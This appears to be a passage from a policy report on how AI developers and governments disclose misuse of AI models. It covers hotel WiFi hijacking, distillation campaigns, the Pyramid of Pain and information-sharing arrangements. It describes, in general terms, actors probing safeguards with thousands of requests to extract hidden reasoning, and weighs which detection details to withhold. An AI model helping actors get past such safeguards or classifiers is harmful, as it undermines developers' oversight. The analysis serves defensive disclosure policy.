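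Governments can also act against equipment that isn't theirs. In April 2026, the FBI and the US Justice Department announced that they had disrupted infrastructure used by Russian military intelligence, with a court's permission, according to the military news site SOFX. Since at least August 2025, the hackers, known as APT28, had been taking control of routers in homes and small offices and redirecting their traffic. An AI developer could have banned the hackers from its models, but it had no power over the routers. Companies can go to court too, and Microsoft has won orders to seize attackers' domains, but companies can't arrest anyone.

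France's VIGINUM, which the government founded in 2021 to detect foreign interference in online debate, has much weaker powers than the FBI. It works with publicly accessible data, the law limits what it may collect, and it can't order a platform to delete anything. An ethics and scientific committee oversees it.

Because VIGINUM relies on public data, outsiders can check much of what it publishes. In February 2024 it described "Portal Kombat", a network of at least 193 websites that republished pro-Russian material for readers in Ukraine and Western countries. Others could visit the sites and continue the research. In 2025, for example, the American company NewsGuard tested AI chatbots on false claims the network had spread and found that the chatbots repeated them about a third of the time.

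An indictment, or formal criminal charge, can contain evidence that no company could obtain. In February 2018 an American grand jury charged 13 Russians and three companies over the work of the Internet Research Agency. The indictment gave the operation's monthly budget, which had exceeded $1.25 million by September 2016, and quoted an email in which an employee told a relative that the FBI had discovered the work. Facebook had published its first findings on the agency five months earlier but could not have known the budget.

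A grand jury hears only the prosecutors' side, so an indictment is only an accusation. A trial tests the evidence but may also force the government to reveal its methods. One of the charged companies, Concord Management, hired American lawyers and demanded the prosecutors' evidence. In March 2020, shortly before the trial, the prosecutors dropped the charges against it, partly to protect sensitive information.

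Even strong legal action may not end an operation. In 2022 Meta reported on "Doppelganger", a Russian campaign known for copying the websites of real newspapers, and attributed it to a Moscow company called the Social Design Agency. In September 2024 the Justice Department seized 32 of the campaign's domains and published an affidavit that quoted the company's internal documents. The affidavit gave much better evidence of who had planned the campaign, but it came nearly two years after Meta's report. In 2026 Meta was still removing Doppelganger's advertisements, and the people behind it had started several smaller campaigns.

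### Do governments publish cases of AI misuse?

Governments have published a few such cases. In July 2024, American, Canadian and Dutch agencies described Meliorator, AI-assisted software that affiliates of the Russian state broadcaster RT had used to run fake accounts on X. A year later, Ukraine's computer emergency team described the APT28 malware that prompted Qwen for commands, almost four months before Google described it. These governments did not need an AI developer to find the misuse first.

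The broadest case is a joint advisory by the NSA, FBI and CISA, announced on 8 September 2026, that accused Chinese companies of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models (NSA, 2026). The advisory named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, according to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology. The agencies said these companies had extracted billions of tokens, the fragments of text that models process, in millions of interactions since at least late 2024. They targeted models including versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok.

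Anthropic published its September report two days later. The section on distillation named seven Chinese developers, all of them also in the advisory except Xiaomi and SenseTime. Only the agencies named StepFun. Anthropic's report was far more detailed. Anthropic counted more than 151 million exchanges by Alibaba alone between May and July 2026, so the agencies' "millions of interactions" looks like a considerable understatement. The agencies may have used older data or preferred a figure that nobody could dispute.

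The agencies judged that the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). An AI developer would struggle to support that claim from its own records, but intelligence agencies might well have evidence for it, such as intercepted messages. The claim is still weaker than saying that the government directed the campaigns.

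The advisory probably doesn't independently confirm that the distillation took place. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had made similar accusations earlier in the year, before the White House took up the subject in April. The developers hold the records of who queried their models, so the agencies must have got at least some of their information from the developers.

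Governments also issue general warnings. The heads of six cyber security agencies from the Five Eyes countries signed *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026) on 22 June. The Five Eyes is an intelligence-sharing group made up of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. The agencies expected frontier AI models to exceed the industry's expectations and transform both attack and defence, and wrote that "the timeline is not years, it is months". They told business leaders to disconnect systems that don't need to be online, install security updates faster, replace outdated systems, limit who has access and prepare for break-ins.

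The three-page statement names no attackers and includes no cases or indicators, so readers can't check it as they could check a threat report. The agencies admitted that their advice was not new. They may have based their forecast on secret evidence or on what AI companies had already announced. Later events have supported at least part of the forecast. The agencies warned that AI was shortening the time between the discovery of a flaw and its use by attackers, and Google's tracker of 16 November 2026 described automated systems that studied software updates and built attacks from them.

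### The hotel WiFi campaign

ReliaQuest, Microsoft and Anthropic each investigated the hotel WiFi campaign and saw different parts of it.

A hotel's WiFi equipment gives guests' devices the address of each website they visit. The attackers took control of this equipment and changed the addresses, so a guest who tried to reach a Microsoft service could end up on the attackers' server. Some guests saw a fake software update that installed spyware. Others saw what looked like a normal request to approve a sign-in, and approving it gave the attackers access to their Microsoft 365 accounts.

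Capraro and colleagues described the campaign on 23 July 2026. Four days later, ThaiCERT's *Attack via Hotel Wi-Fi Targets Microsoft 365 Account Credentials* (2026) passed the warning on to readers in Thailand. On 31 July, Microsoft (2026) published a report on the campaign, which it calls CaptiveCrunch. Anthropic published its account of GTG-20006 on 10 September.

| Question | Capraro and colleagues | Microsoft | Anthropic |
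|---|---|---|---|
| When did it begin? | By June 2026 | Early May 2026, with related phishing since February | No date for the hotel attacks |
| How did the attackers get in? | Possibly through exposed controls and weak passwords | Unknown, but perhaps through services that many venues shared | With compromised administrator credentials, after breaking into at least three hotel WiFi vendors |
| Whom did it affect? | Travelling staff from finance, law, health care, energy and other industries | Users of hotel and similar networks in several countries | Mainly people connected to Ukraine, including officials and drone makers |
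| What did AI do? | Not discussed | Supported "a significant portion" of the operations | Helped at every stage, from choosing targets to sorting stolen data |
| Who was responsible? | Methods like APT28's, but no attribution | Storm-2945, part of Midnight Blizzard | An actor consistent with public reporting on Midnight Blizzard |

Microsoft contributed most of the technical detail about the attack on travellers. It analysed two pieces of malware, which it named CornFlake and ChocoShell, and published searches that security teams could run to find them. CornFlake could record keystrokes, sound and video, and ChocoShell stole passwords and login tokens. Microsoft also listed 12 indicators with the date it first saw each one.

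Anthropic explained that the attackers combined information stolen from hotels' management systems with data from guests' devices to choose whom to pursue further. The same actor took over WhatsApp accounts, including those of at least two former senior Ukrainian officials, and broke into services that stream video from security cameras. A security team that studied only the hotel networks would probably not have connected these operations.

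The different lists of victims don't necessarily conflict. A hacked gateway could redirect everyone on the hotel's network, so ReliaQuest would see employees from many industries. Anthropic could see which guests interested the attackers.

There is good evidence that the companies were describing the same campaign. Seven of the eight indicators ReliaQuest published, including all four domains, also appear on Microsoft's list. Anthropic's list of the actor's malware includes CloudSyncSvc, and Microsoft found that CornFlake disguised itself as a "Cloud Sync Service". Anthropic and Microsoft both described fake updates, fraudulent sign-in requests and malware that stopped security software from updating. Anthropic's finding about the WiFi vendors also fits Microsoft's suspicion that the attackers had access to shared services.

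Attribution is less settled. The Record's *Russian hackers hijack hotel Wi-Fi networks to spy on travelers, Microsoft says* notes that Microsoft and ReliaQuest pointed to different Russian groups. Western governments link APT28 to military intelligence, the GRU, and Midnight Blizzard to the foreign intelligence service, the SVR.

Capraro and colleagues had been cautious, noting that the hotel attackers used different servers from APT28 and redirected traffic less selectively, which might suggest a less careful group. Microsoft acknowledged the similarities with APT28 but found closer ones with an earlier Midnight Blizzard operation, including the fraudulent sign-in requests, the way the attackers copied email and the choice of victims. Microsoft's conclusion is probably better, because the company runs the email accounts that both operations attacked and had followed the earlier operation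 throughout 2025.

Anthropic adds little independent support for the attribution. The company wrote only that its own attribution was consistent with public reporting, and referred readers to Microsoft's report. Microsoft had thanked Anthropic and OpenAI for helping with its investigation. Anthropic had some evidence of its own, because one operator spoke Russian and the targets suited Russian espionage, but this evidence would fit the GRU as well as the SVR.

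Neither Microsoft nor Anthropic established how the attackers first obtained the administrators' credentials. They didn't say how many travellers had accounts or devices compromised, or name the hotels and vendors, so guests can't tell from the reports whether they were at risk. It is also unclear how much the campaign depended on AI. Microsoft wrote that the sign-in trick did not appear fundamentally new, and Midnight Blizzard had used it since August 2024.

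## Publishing without revealing how misuse is detected

The Russian hackers behind the hotel attacks broke into at least three companies that run guest WiFi, and Anthropic did not name them in its September 2026 report. Naming the companies would have let hotels check whether they used one of these suppliers. But it could also have attracted other hackers while the companies were still repairing their systems, and victims who expect publicity may be slower to ask for help. AI developers face similar choices about many of the details in a case study, and some of those details would also show people how to escape detection.

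### Reasons to publish details, and reasons not to

Other companies can search for an attacker only if they know what to look for. Outsiders also need evidence to check a claim, which is why researchers complained when Anthropic published no indicators for GTG-1002. And some victims will find out what happened to them only if a report is specific. When Anthropic reported on the dating apps with invented users, it named ten of the more than 20 apps, including Luma, Haven and Gracechat. Somebody who had confided in a match on Haven could then learn that the match may well have been software. They could not have learned this from a report that mentioned only "several dating apps".

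Details can also show actors which habits gave them away. The users in GTG-34001, who worked for Iranian propaganda institutions, hid their location with VPNs and foreign phone numbers, but Anthropic explained that they had repeatedly told Claude where they were and whom they worked for, and had left official footers on their documents. Readers needed this evidence to judge the attribution, but other propagandists could use it to avoid the same mistakes.

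Attackers may also learn from a report which methods work. This risk seems small when the method is already public. For example, Anthropic described how GTG-10007 organised its agents to look for software flaws, but free frameworks such as PentAGI already automate much of an attack. The attack method that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 spread widely in the following months, but better models and public frameworks are enough to explain the spread.

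Publishing is riskier when a defence isn't ready, so security researchers who find a flaw in a program usually give its maker time to fix it first. In its section on distillation, Anthropic outlined how Moonshot and DeepSeek had obtained Claude's hidden reasoning, and said it was still introducing new defences. Those two companies already knew the method, but other developers may not have.

Technical details can also implicate people who did nothing wrong. In June 2026 Anthropic banned an account that was building a platform to profile social media users in Iran and the Persian Gulf, apparently for a surveillance company called S2T Unlocking Cyberspace. Anthropic published the hashtags that the platform tracked and warned that they were not indicators of the actor. Without the warning, a careless reader might have mistaken people who used the hashtags for the platform's operators, when some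 of them were probably its targets.

Finally, publishing may deprive a developer of a source of information, because each published case reminds other researchers that somebody may be reading their conversations with a model. One of the scientists in the biology cases wrote quarterly progress reports with Claude and told it to keep the descriptions of a toxin and some viral proteins vague, so Anthropic knew more about the research than the reports' official readers would. Anthropic argued, perhaps rightly, that AI developers will increasingly learn things about such risks that even governments don't know.

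### What a ban already tells the actor

A banned actor already knows that the company caught it, which is one argument against secrecy, but the actor may not know how. An operator who used a VPN, a stolen credit card and some alarming prompts can't tell which of them led to the ban. Some video game companies use this uncertainty by waiting and then banning many cheaters at once, so that the people who write cheating software can't easily work out what the company detected.

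A ban also reaches fewer people than a public report, because only those who lose their accounts learn of it. Even the people affected may misunderstand it. When Anthropic closed the reseller's account that served more than a dozen customers, those customers may have known only that a cheap service had stopped working.

The reply is much stronger for facts about an actor's own conduct. The operator in Bangladesh obviously knew about the 29 Claude accounts. Anthropic also published the name of the operator's program and the size of each batch (15 headlines, three stories and 15 image prompts). In the same case study, it wrote that it had built detections around the operation's "behavioral signatures". Those detections probably don't depend on the numbers, since Anthropic was willing to publish them.

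Actors can also learn about safeguards by testing them, which limits what secrecy can achieve. One AI developer tried more than 12,000 requests to find out which would make Claude reveal its reasoning. Claude rejected most of them, but Anthropic found that the developer then used the successful ones in a larger campaign. Keeping a safeguard secret may therefore only delay actors from getting around it, and the delay is shorter for those who can make thousands of attempts.

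### The Pyramid of Pain

In *The Pyramid of Pain* (2013), the security researcher David Bianco proposed ranking indicators by the "pain", or trouble, they cause an attacker when defenders can recognise and block them. He wrote it shortly after Mandiant's report on the Chinese hacking group APT1, because most people were discussing the report's long list of domain names rather than an appendix he thought more valuable, which covered the traces left by more than 40 of the group's tools.

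| Level, from top to bottom | What an attacker has to do once defenders block it |
|---|---|
| Tactics, techniques and procedures | Learn a new way of working |
| Tools | Find or write another program and learn to use it |
| Network and host artifacts (traces that a tool leaves) | Work out what gave the tool away and fix it |
| Domain names | Register and set up a new one, which may take a day or two to work everywhere |
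| Network addresses | Switch to another, sometimes without even noticing |
| File fingerprints | Change any part of the file |

AI has weakened the lower levels of the pyramid. Virtualization Review's *Pyramid of Pain and AI* (2026) argues that attackers can now change files, addresses and domains so quickly that "the bottom of the pyramid is breaking down". It puts the number of new malicious files at about 560,000 a day. GTG-20006's agents, for example, rebuilt its malware whenever a security product detected it. Anthropic concluded that AI had "inverted the cost back onto defenders", who could previously slow an attacker down with each new detection.

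The lower levels are still useful. Old indicators can reveal past break-ins. They can also confirm that two companies are describing the same attackers, as they did in the hotel campaign.

The upper levels, however, produce more false alarms. A file fingerprint almost never matches the wrong file, but innocent people often behave like attackers. Someone copying thousands of emails may be a spy or an administrator making a backup. MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense has built on Bianco's work since 2023, and *Summiting the Pyramid* (Adams, Daszczyszak and Luke, 2024) calls in its subtitle for detection that is both "robust and accurate".

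Bianco used the pyramid to advise defenders on what to look for. If the same reasoning applies to publishing, a company should be most willing to describe attackers' techniques, since these are the most useful to other defenders and the hardest for attackers to give up.

But an AI developer also notices habits that don't fit this pattern, such as a stock phrase that a group pastes into every prompt. The phrase has more in common with the middle level of the pyramid than the top, even though it looks like behaviour, because the group could drop it in a minute. Bianco's example of the middle level was a scanning tool that could be identified by a stray space in the label it sent to websites, which the attacker could easily correct after finding it. A bank or hospital also couldn't search for the stock phrase, because only the developer sees the prompts.

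### Weighing four kinds of detail

The details in a case study can be sorted by what it costs to disclose them. Some are facts that the ban has already revealed. Others concern infrastructure, which the actor can replace, or habits that are costly to change. The last kind is information about how a classifier works. For each, a company can compare the attacks that other defenders would stop with the detection it would lose:

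net benefit = attacks others stop − (attacks the developer would have stopped × extra chance that actors change)

Suppose a developer has banned a group that breaks into banks and expects it to come back. The numbers here are invented. The "extra chance" counts only changes caused by the report, since an actor may well change its domains after a ban anyway.

| Detail | Attacks others stop | Attacks the developer would have stopped with it | Extra chance that actors change | Net benefit |
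|---|---|---|---|---|
| The banned accounts wrote phishing emails to bank staff | 2 | 0 | 0% | +2 |
| A domain the group uses | 6 | 4 | 25% | 6 − 1 = +5 |
| The group's way of stealing email once it is inside a network | 10 | 10 | 20% | 10 − 2 = +8 |
| What makes a classifier flag a prompt | 1 | 50 | 40% | 1 − 20 = −19 |

The developer would lose little by publishing the domain. It could use the domain to recognise the group when it returns, but the group would probably have abandoned the domain anyway. The method of stealing email is even more useful to other defenders, and the group would have to retrain its members to stop using it. The developer would lose more by publishing the classifier, because it catches many other groups, and all of them can read the report. Other defenders would gain almost nothing from it, since they don't see the prompts. With these numbers, publishing it would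 make sense only if the classifier stopped fewer than three attacks.

"Behaviour" is too broad a category for deciding what to publish. A method of stealing email and a stock phrase are both habits, but the developer should publish only the first. Suppose that publishing the phrase would help others stop one attack, that the developer could use it to stop ten if the group kept using it, and that the group would be 90 per cent likely to drop it once it was published. Publication would then help others stop one attack but leave the developer able to stop nine fewer on average, for a net benefit of 1 − 9 = −8.

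The formula leaves out the value of letting outsiders check a claim. Publishing a domain name might be worthwhile even if it stopped no attacks, because a security firm could use it to confirm or refute a disputed attribution.

It also doesn't cover safeguards that work even if everyone knows about them. Cryptographers have long held that a cipher should be secure even when the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Some of Anthropic's measures against distillation come fairly close to this standard. With Fable 5.1, for instance, the company stopped new accounts that connect their own software from altering the earlier parts of a conversation in which Claude had reasoned, and it encrypts the reasoning. Anthropic could announce this restriction because knowing about it doesn't let users remove it. A classifier that judges ambiguous text will never be as robust, because the user chooses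 the text.

### What Anthropic prints and what it keeps back

Anthropic's September 2026 report mostly follows the order that the example suggests.

| Kind of detail | What Anthropic did with it |
|---|---|
| Domains, network addresses and accounts | Printed them for many hacking, influence and fraud cases |
| Traces that malware leaves on a computer or network | Printed them for some cases, such as GTG-30006, an Iranian actor that built spyware |
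| Working habits, such as batch sizes and document templates | Described many of them |
| "Behavioral signatures" used in new detections | Mentioned them in five of the nine influence cases, but did not explain them |
| New classifiers | Named their subjects, but not how they work |
| Details of how the dating apps appeared in app stores | Sent the specifics to Apple and Google |
| Biology cases | Withheld the institutions and countries, but named the virus or virus family in three of the five |

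For the dating apps, Anthropic said it published only infrastructure that it judged to be "operator-controlled and useful to the community". This is a sensible rule, because defenders can block a domain that belongs to the operator without harming anyone else. Blocking a commercial VPN's exit point, such as the one Anthropic observed in two related Chinese surveillance cases, could also block the VPN's other customers.

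Anthropic was much less open about detection. It reported that it had recently launched classifiers for high-yield explosives and weapons development, but didn't say what triggers them or how often they are wrong. Guru and colleagues, writing about the 832 banned accounts, were only slightly more specific. They reported that Anthropic had expanded its classifiers and its "probes", which are typically small detectors that read a model's internal activity. They also listed some patterns that Anthropic was developing new signals to detect, such as an agent that carries out many steps of an attack by itself. A hacker could learn from this that Anthropic is looking for autonomous attacks, but would presumably have guessed that already.

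Guru and colleagues also removed anything that would identify an actor, which is another way to publish safely. Someone who reads that most of the banned hackers used Claude to avoid detection can't tell which of their own prompts Anthropic noticed. But removing these details also makes the findings harder to check, because nobody outside the company can look up the accounts.

The biology section is less consistent. Anthropic wrote that it was withholding "the specific biological agents or research techniques involved", but it named chikungunya, avian influenza and the orthopoxviruses, and outlined the aims of the research. It left out the particular mutations, genes and toxins. This was probably the right level of detail, because readers need to know roughly which virus the research concerns to judge whether it is dangerous, and the name of a well-known virus doesn't help someone make it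 more harmful.

### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI and Google disclose as little about detection as Anthropic does, as their cases of the Russian-speaking malware developer and the group UNC2814 show. They differ more from Anthropic in the details that are least risky to disclose. Anthropic lists indicators, which Martin found missing from similar reporting by OpenAI. Google's May 2026 tracker also lacked such a list, but it included codes for attackers' techniques, which belong at the top of Bianco's pyramid. The need to protect detection methods is a poor explanation for leaving out a hacker's old domains, because the hacker will probably replace them after the ban. OpenAI and Google may have shared these domains privately, and Google's paying security customers may receive more than the public does.

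In its influence cases, OpenAI often relies on evidence from outside ChatGPT. For example, anyone could check the Burke Institute's copied articles, which supported OpenAI's account without revealing how it had found the users. This approach works well for propaganda, which operators have to publish, but not for hacking, where most of the evidence is on the victims' computers.

### Telling different people different amounts

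A company can share information about misuse with selected people without publishing it. Security teams commonly use the labels of the Traffic Light Protocol to show who may see the information they share. FIRST, an international association of incident response teams, maintains the current version. The right-hand column below shows how an AI developer might use the labels in the invented bank case.

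| Label | Who may see the information | Possible use |
|---|---|---|
| Red | Only the people who receive it directly | The name of a suspect, for a police officer |
| Amber+Strict | The recipient's organisation | A list of stolen passwords, for the bank that lost them |
| Amber | The recipient's organisation and its clients, if they need it | A server the group is preparing, for a security firm that protects banks |
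| Green | The recipient's wider professional community | The group's newest method, for banks' security teams |
| Clear | Anyone | The domains in the public report |

The labels depend on trust, and they limit who may see the information but not how recipients use it. A bank that immediately blocks a domain shared in confidence may alert the attackers, even if it tells nobody about the domain.

AI developers have a more formal arrangement through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body launched in 2023. In March 2025 all its members signed a voluntary agreement to exchange information about threats, vulnerabilities and advances in capability, according to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May 2026) lists six participating companies: Anthropic, Amazon,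 Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

The agreement covers three kinds of information: weaknesses in models and their safeguards; threats, by which the Forum means attempts to get unauthorised access to models or manipulate them; and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons or hacking. Unlike the Traffic Light Protocol, the agreement also limits what recipients may do with the information. They can use it only for safety and security, for example to improve detection, test models or prepare for incidents.

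Sharing privately suits the details that are most dangerous to publish. In the bank example, publishing the stock phrase had a net benefit of −8. If the developer told only the other five companies, those companies might still stop one attack, and the chance of the group finding out might fall from 90 to 5 per cent. The net benefit would then be 1 − 0.5 = +0.5, a small gain.

The Frontier Model Forum kept the agreement narrow because it thought that under vague arrangements, members receive too much "low-value noise" or the information doesn't reach the people who need it. As a result, much of the misuse in threat reports seems to fall outside the agreement. For example, a propagandist who pays for ChatGPT and asks for 50 social media posts hasn't broken into a model or used a catastrophic capability. But OpenAI told Anthropic about the Kenyan campaign, so the companies also share information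 about ordinary misuse, whether or not through the Forum.

It is hard to tell how well the agreement works. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, a progress update on the first year, reports that members exchanged security vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks, and that this helped them make their models safer. It gives no figures and no example of an attack the exchange prevented. The Forum also plans to share some tools that are too sensitive to release publicly.

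Private channels can leak, and the risk grows with the number of recipients. In 2025 Microsoft restricted some Chinese companies' access to its early warnings about software flaws, after suspicions that a leak had helped hackers attack its SharePoint software. AI developers' partners are also targets. The criminals labelled GTG-50020 broke into an AI vendor's testing environment and stole its keys to several companies' models.

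### Victims and governments

Victims often need details that nobody else should have. Anthropic contacted victims of the suspected ShinyHunters criminals, as well as authorities and industry partners. But in one of those attacks, the criminals broke into a software provider and took data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers. An AI developer that warns only the provider has to rely on it to tell those customers. The public report didn't name the provider, so a customer who never got a message couldn't have learned from the report that they were affected.

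Governments may need details about misuse that the public doesn't. In one case, an actor linked to Iran used Claude to compile handbooks for targeting American naval forces in the region. The material included a list of US personnel taken from the captions of public military photographs. Anthropic gave intelligence to government authorities and publicly described the kinds of sources used. The navy would need the names to protect those people, but other readers needed only the warning that photo captions can be dangerous.

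### Which channels were working in 2026

Security firms were already sharing information routinely. *As the Frontier Scales, Shared Intelligence Matters More* (Brown, 2026) described how the security company Trinity Cyber contributed several thousand indicators a week to the Cyber Threat Alliance, an association of such firms, and received other members' indicators and unpublished research in return. This advance notice lets members prepare their defences before attackers can read the research. The Frontier Model Forum's exchange was also operating, but only among its six member companies.

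The American government's plans were less advanced. In January 2025 CISA (2025) published a voluntary playbook for companies that want to tell it about AI-related security incidents. President Trump's AI Action Plan then called for a dedicated information-sharing centre, the AI-ISAC. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the plan assigned this work to the Office of the National Cyber Director, the Department of Homeland Security and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026), the centre was still under discussion in February 2026 and a CISA official had no completion date.

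In July, CISA also created ANCHOR-CI to widen information sharing across critical infrastructure such as power and water (Edwards, 2026, *CISA Forms ANCHOR-CI Framework to Strengthen Critical Infrastructure Security*). The same month, the White House announced a group that would bring AI developers together with essential services (Insurance Journal, 2026, *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says*). The group focuses on software flaws that AI systems discover, rather than on people who misuse AI. A hospital could learn from the group which program to update, but not necessarily who was attacking hospitals.

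Others were still proposing new channels. *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) called for an "AI threat fusion center". In August an alliance that includes Nvidia announced plans for a Shared AI Findings Exchange (Muncaster, 2026, *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*).

Creating more centres may not help. The Internet Governance Project's *Defending Cyberspace* (2026) argues that government clearinghouses "fail to deliver timely, actionable value" and that a new one for AI would mainly extend the state's control over the technology. The AI-ISAC's slow start supports the complaint about timeliness. But companies will still need a way to reach governments, because a group like the Forum can't protect sailors or arrest anyone. The direct contacts that Anthropic and OpenAI already use may matter more than any of the new institutions, although outsiders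 can see very little of those contacts.

### Do actors change their behaviour after a report?

The argument for secrecy assumes that actors read these reports and adapt. Actors do adapt to bans and safeguards. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts that Alibaba was using for distillation, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. Zhipu, another Chinese developer, gave up on distilling Fable's hacking abilities after Anthropic's safeguards spoiled the results, and turned to other models. But both companies were reacting to what Anthropic did on its platform, and they would probably have done the same if it had published nothing.

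There is little evidence about the effects of publication itself. In the clearest example, which is rather trivial, the Burke Institute corrected an author's name on its website after OpenAI published its report. The correction did not help hide the operators' use of ChatGPT.

Politology made a more serious change when it tightened its rules for using language models. But it did this in response to the leak of its internal documents, months before Anthropic described its work with Claude.

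Mandiant found that APT1 was less active for several months after the 2013 report and replaced some of the infrastructure that the report had exposed. This fits Bianco's pyramid, since domains and addresses are easy to change. It also suggests that a report can disrupt attackers for a while even when it helps them see what they did wrong.

AI developers could test how their own reports affect detection. They usually ban an actor weeks or months before they publish, so they could compare how often they detect the actor returning before the report comes out and after. A sharp drop after publication would suggest that the report had revealed something that helped the actor evade detection. None of the three companies has published such a comparison.

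## Company interests and legal duties

AI developers leave details out of threat reports to protect their detection methods, but they must have other reasons for publishing the reports at all. In each report, a company admits that people used its product to hack, spy or deceive, and hardly any law requires it to do so. The company's reasons for publishing may affect which cases it chooses and how it describes them.

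### Why companies publish, and why they might stop

Anthropic wrote in September 2026 that it had "a responsibility to disclose malicious misuse of our services". Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026), in *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, add that real cases can inform AI policy and make companies more accountable. Both have some interest in disclosure, since Wallace works for the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that publishes recommendations on it, and Allison-Hope has the Partnership as a client.

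Publishing these reports also serves companies' own interests. A report may deter some fraudsters by reminding them that investigators can read their conversations, and it can protect the company's reputation. If Anthropic had published nothing about the radio operation in the Central African Republic, the public would have known the company mainly as a supplier of the operation's AI tools.

Some publishers also sell security products, which are easier to sell when attackers seem frightening. Google put an invitation to request a demonstration near the top of its February 2026 tracker, but the tracker was rather restrained and reported no "breakthrough capabilities" among state hackers or propagandists. OpenAI and Anthropic have a different commercial interest, because a report that attackers used their model to break into a company also advertises how capable the model is.

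Reports can also influence policy. Forrester's *AI Vendor Threat Research And Cybersecurity’s Cynicism Problem* discusses them alongside Anthropic's and OpenAI's economic policy papers. It also argues that too many organisations treat the reports as "background noise" instead of using them to improve their defences.

David Agranovich, who founded Meta's threat-disruption team and now works on security at Google, doubts that these benefits are enough. After Anthropic's September report, he warned that some journalists would describe the misuse of Claude without mentioning that the public knew about it only because Anthropic had investigated. "If we don't incentivize (or require) companies to share this stuff, they'll stop," he wrote, according to Martin.

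The coverage partly proved him right. The Next Web's headline, *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*, mentions only the misuse, although the article begins by explaining that Anthropic detected and stopped it.

Companies may worry about lawsuits, because a victim's lawyer could use a published case to argue that the developer should have noticed the attack sooner. The Frontier Model Forum warned in May 2026 that information sharing quickly loses its value if participants fear penalties, legal liability or a competitive disadvantage.

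Agranovich's warning had not come true by the autumn of 2026, when OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were all still publishing threat reports. But a voluntary practice can easily end. Twitter, for example, made no public additions to its archive of propaganda accounts after 2021.

### The campaigns against data centres and OpenAI

OpenAI's June 2026 report is a good test of whether self-interest affects what companies report, because OpenAI depends on large data centres and was a target of one of the two campaigns.

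In the "Data Center Bandwagon" campaign, users had ChatGPT write posts blaming data centres and AI for rising electricity bills. They also asked for comic strips about capacity auctions, in which a grid operator pays power companies to be available when demand peaks. The strips used reporting from a real regional newspaper to make the case that ordinary households would end up paying for the data centres. Accounts that were probably fake then posted the material on X, with links to real news stories.

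OpenAI thought the users probably worked for a private Chinese technology company that had provincial governments as clients. It did not explain how it reached this conclusion, but the users had uploaded a strategy report and asked ChatGPT to edit their work reports, and these documents may have indicated who employed them. The users also tried to harass Chinese dissidents abroad. ChatGPT refused to write personal attacks on one of them, Li Ying, known online as "Teacher Li".

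In the "Tech and Tariffs" campaign, the users' vocabulary resembled that of China's public security system. One user called the campaign's accounts a "water army", a Chinese term for accounts that flood online discussions. OpenAI linked this campaign to X accounts that had claimed since late 2025 that someone had stolen ChatGPT users' data. Accounts from both groups quoted the same unrelated post within a few hours of each other, and every account that quoted it looked fake. This is reasonable evidence of coordination, especially because X appeared to have suspended the accounts independently.

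OpenAI called the claims about stolen data "entirely false". It is in the best position to know, but it would also have a strong reason to deny a breach, and readers have no evidence beyond its statement.

The company compared the campaign to a Chinese network's attacks in 2022 on three rare-earth mining companies, including the Australian company Lynas. It noted that Chinese five-year plans had made rare earths and AI national priorities. The comparison is reasonable, but those plans cover so many industries that many targets would fit. OpenAI also had no prompts that could reveal the motive for the stolen-data posts, because the operators had apparently not used its models to write the posts.

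OpenAI did not exaggerate the campaigns' success. In its announcement, it acknowledged that people were already concerned about energy prices and reported "no evidence of meaningful breakout". It placed "Tech and Tariffs" in the lowest category of the Breakout Scale. Most of the influence operations OpenAI reports score low, so publishing such a small campaign was not unusual.

The framing is more self-serving. OpenAI described AI infrastructure as "a foundation of US technological leadership" and presented the posts as an attempt to manipulate a debate about it. Its evidence shows only that some Chinese operators joined an argument Americans were already having, but a hurried reader could conclude that opposition to data centres is Chinese propaganda. OpenAI did not publish the number of accounts or posts, so readers can't compare the size of the campaigns with the volume of genuine complaints.

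### Accusing competitors of distillation

An AI developer has a stronger conflict of interest when it accuses a competitor of illicit distillation. It is investigating harm to itself, and it may gain if governments or customers turn against the competitor.

Google was the most restrained. It reported in its February 2026 tracker that researchers and private companies around the world had tried to copy Gemini's abilities, but it named none of them. The one campaign it described involved more than 100,000 prompts, apparently sent to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. Google called distillation without permission a form of intellectual property theft, but acknowledged that it doesn't usually put ordinary users at risk. Because Google named nobody, it gained little over any one competitor, but there was also no accused party to dispute its account.

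Anthropic named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax the same month. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* briefly explains how it identified them. For Moonshot, information attached to the requests matched the public profiles of senior staff. For MiniMax, Anthropic used similar information and evidence from technical infrastructure, then compared the timing with the company's public product plans. This is good evidence if the matches were close, but Anthropic did not publish the data, so outsiders can't tell how close they were.

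In a June letter to Senators Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren, the chair and ranking member of the Senate Banking Committee, Anthropic accused Alibaba of illicitly distilling its models. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba illicitly distilled its models* notes that the letter came before a hearing on AI. The committee oversees export controls, which Anthropic wants upheld, so the letter was lobbying as well as disclosure.

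Anthropic accused Alibaba of distilling Claude through nearly 29 million exchanges from 25,000 fake accounts (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) dates the exchanges from 22 April to 5 June. In September, Anthropic reported a larger figure of more than 151 million exchanges by Alibaba from May to July.

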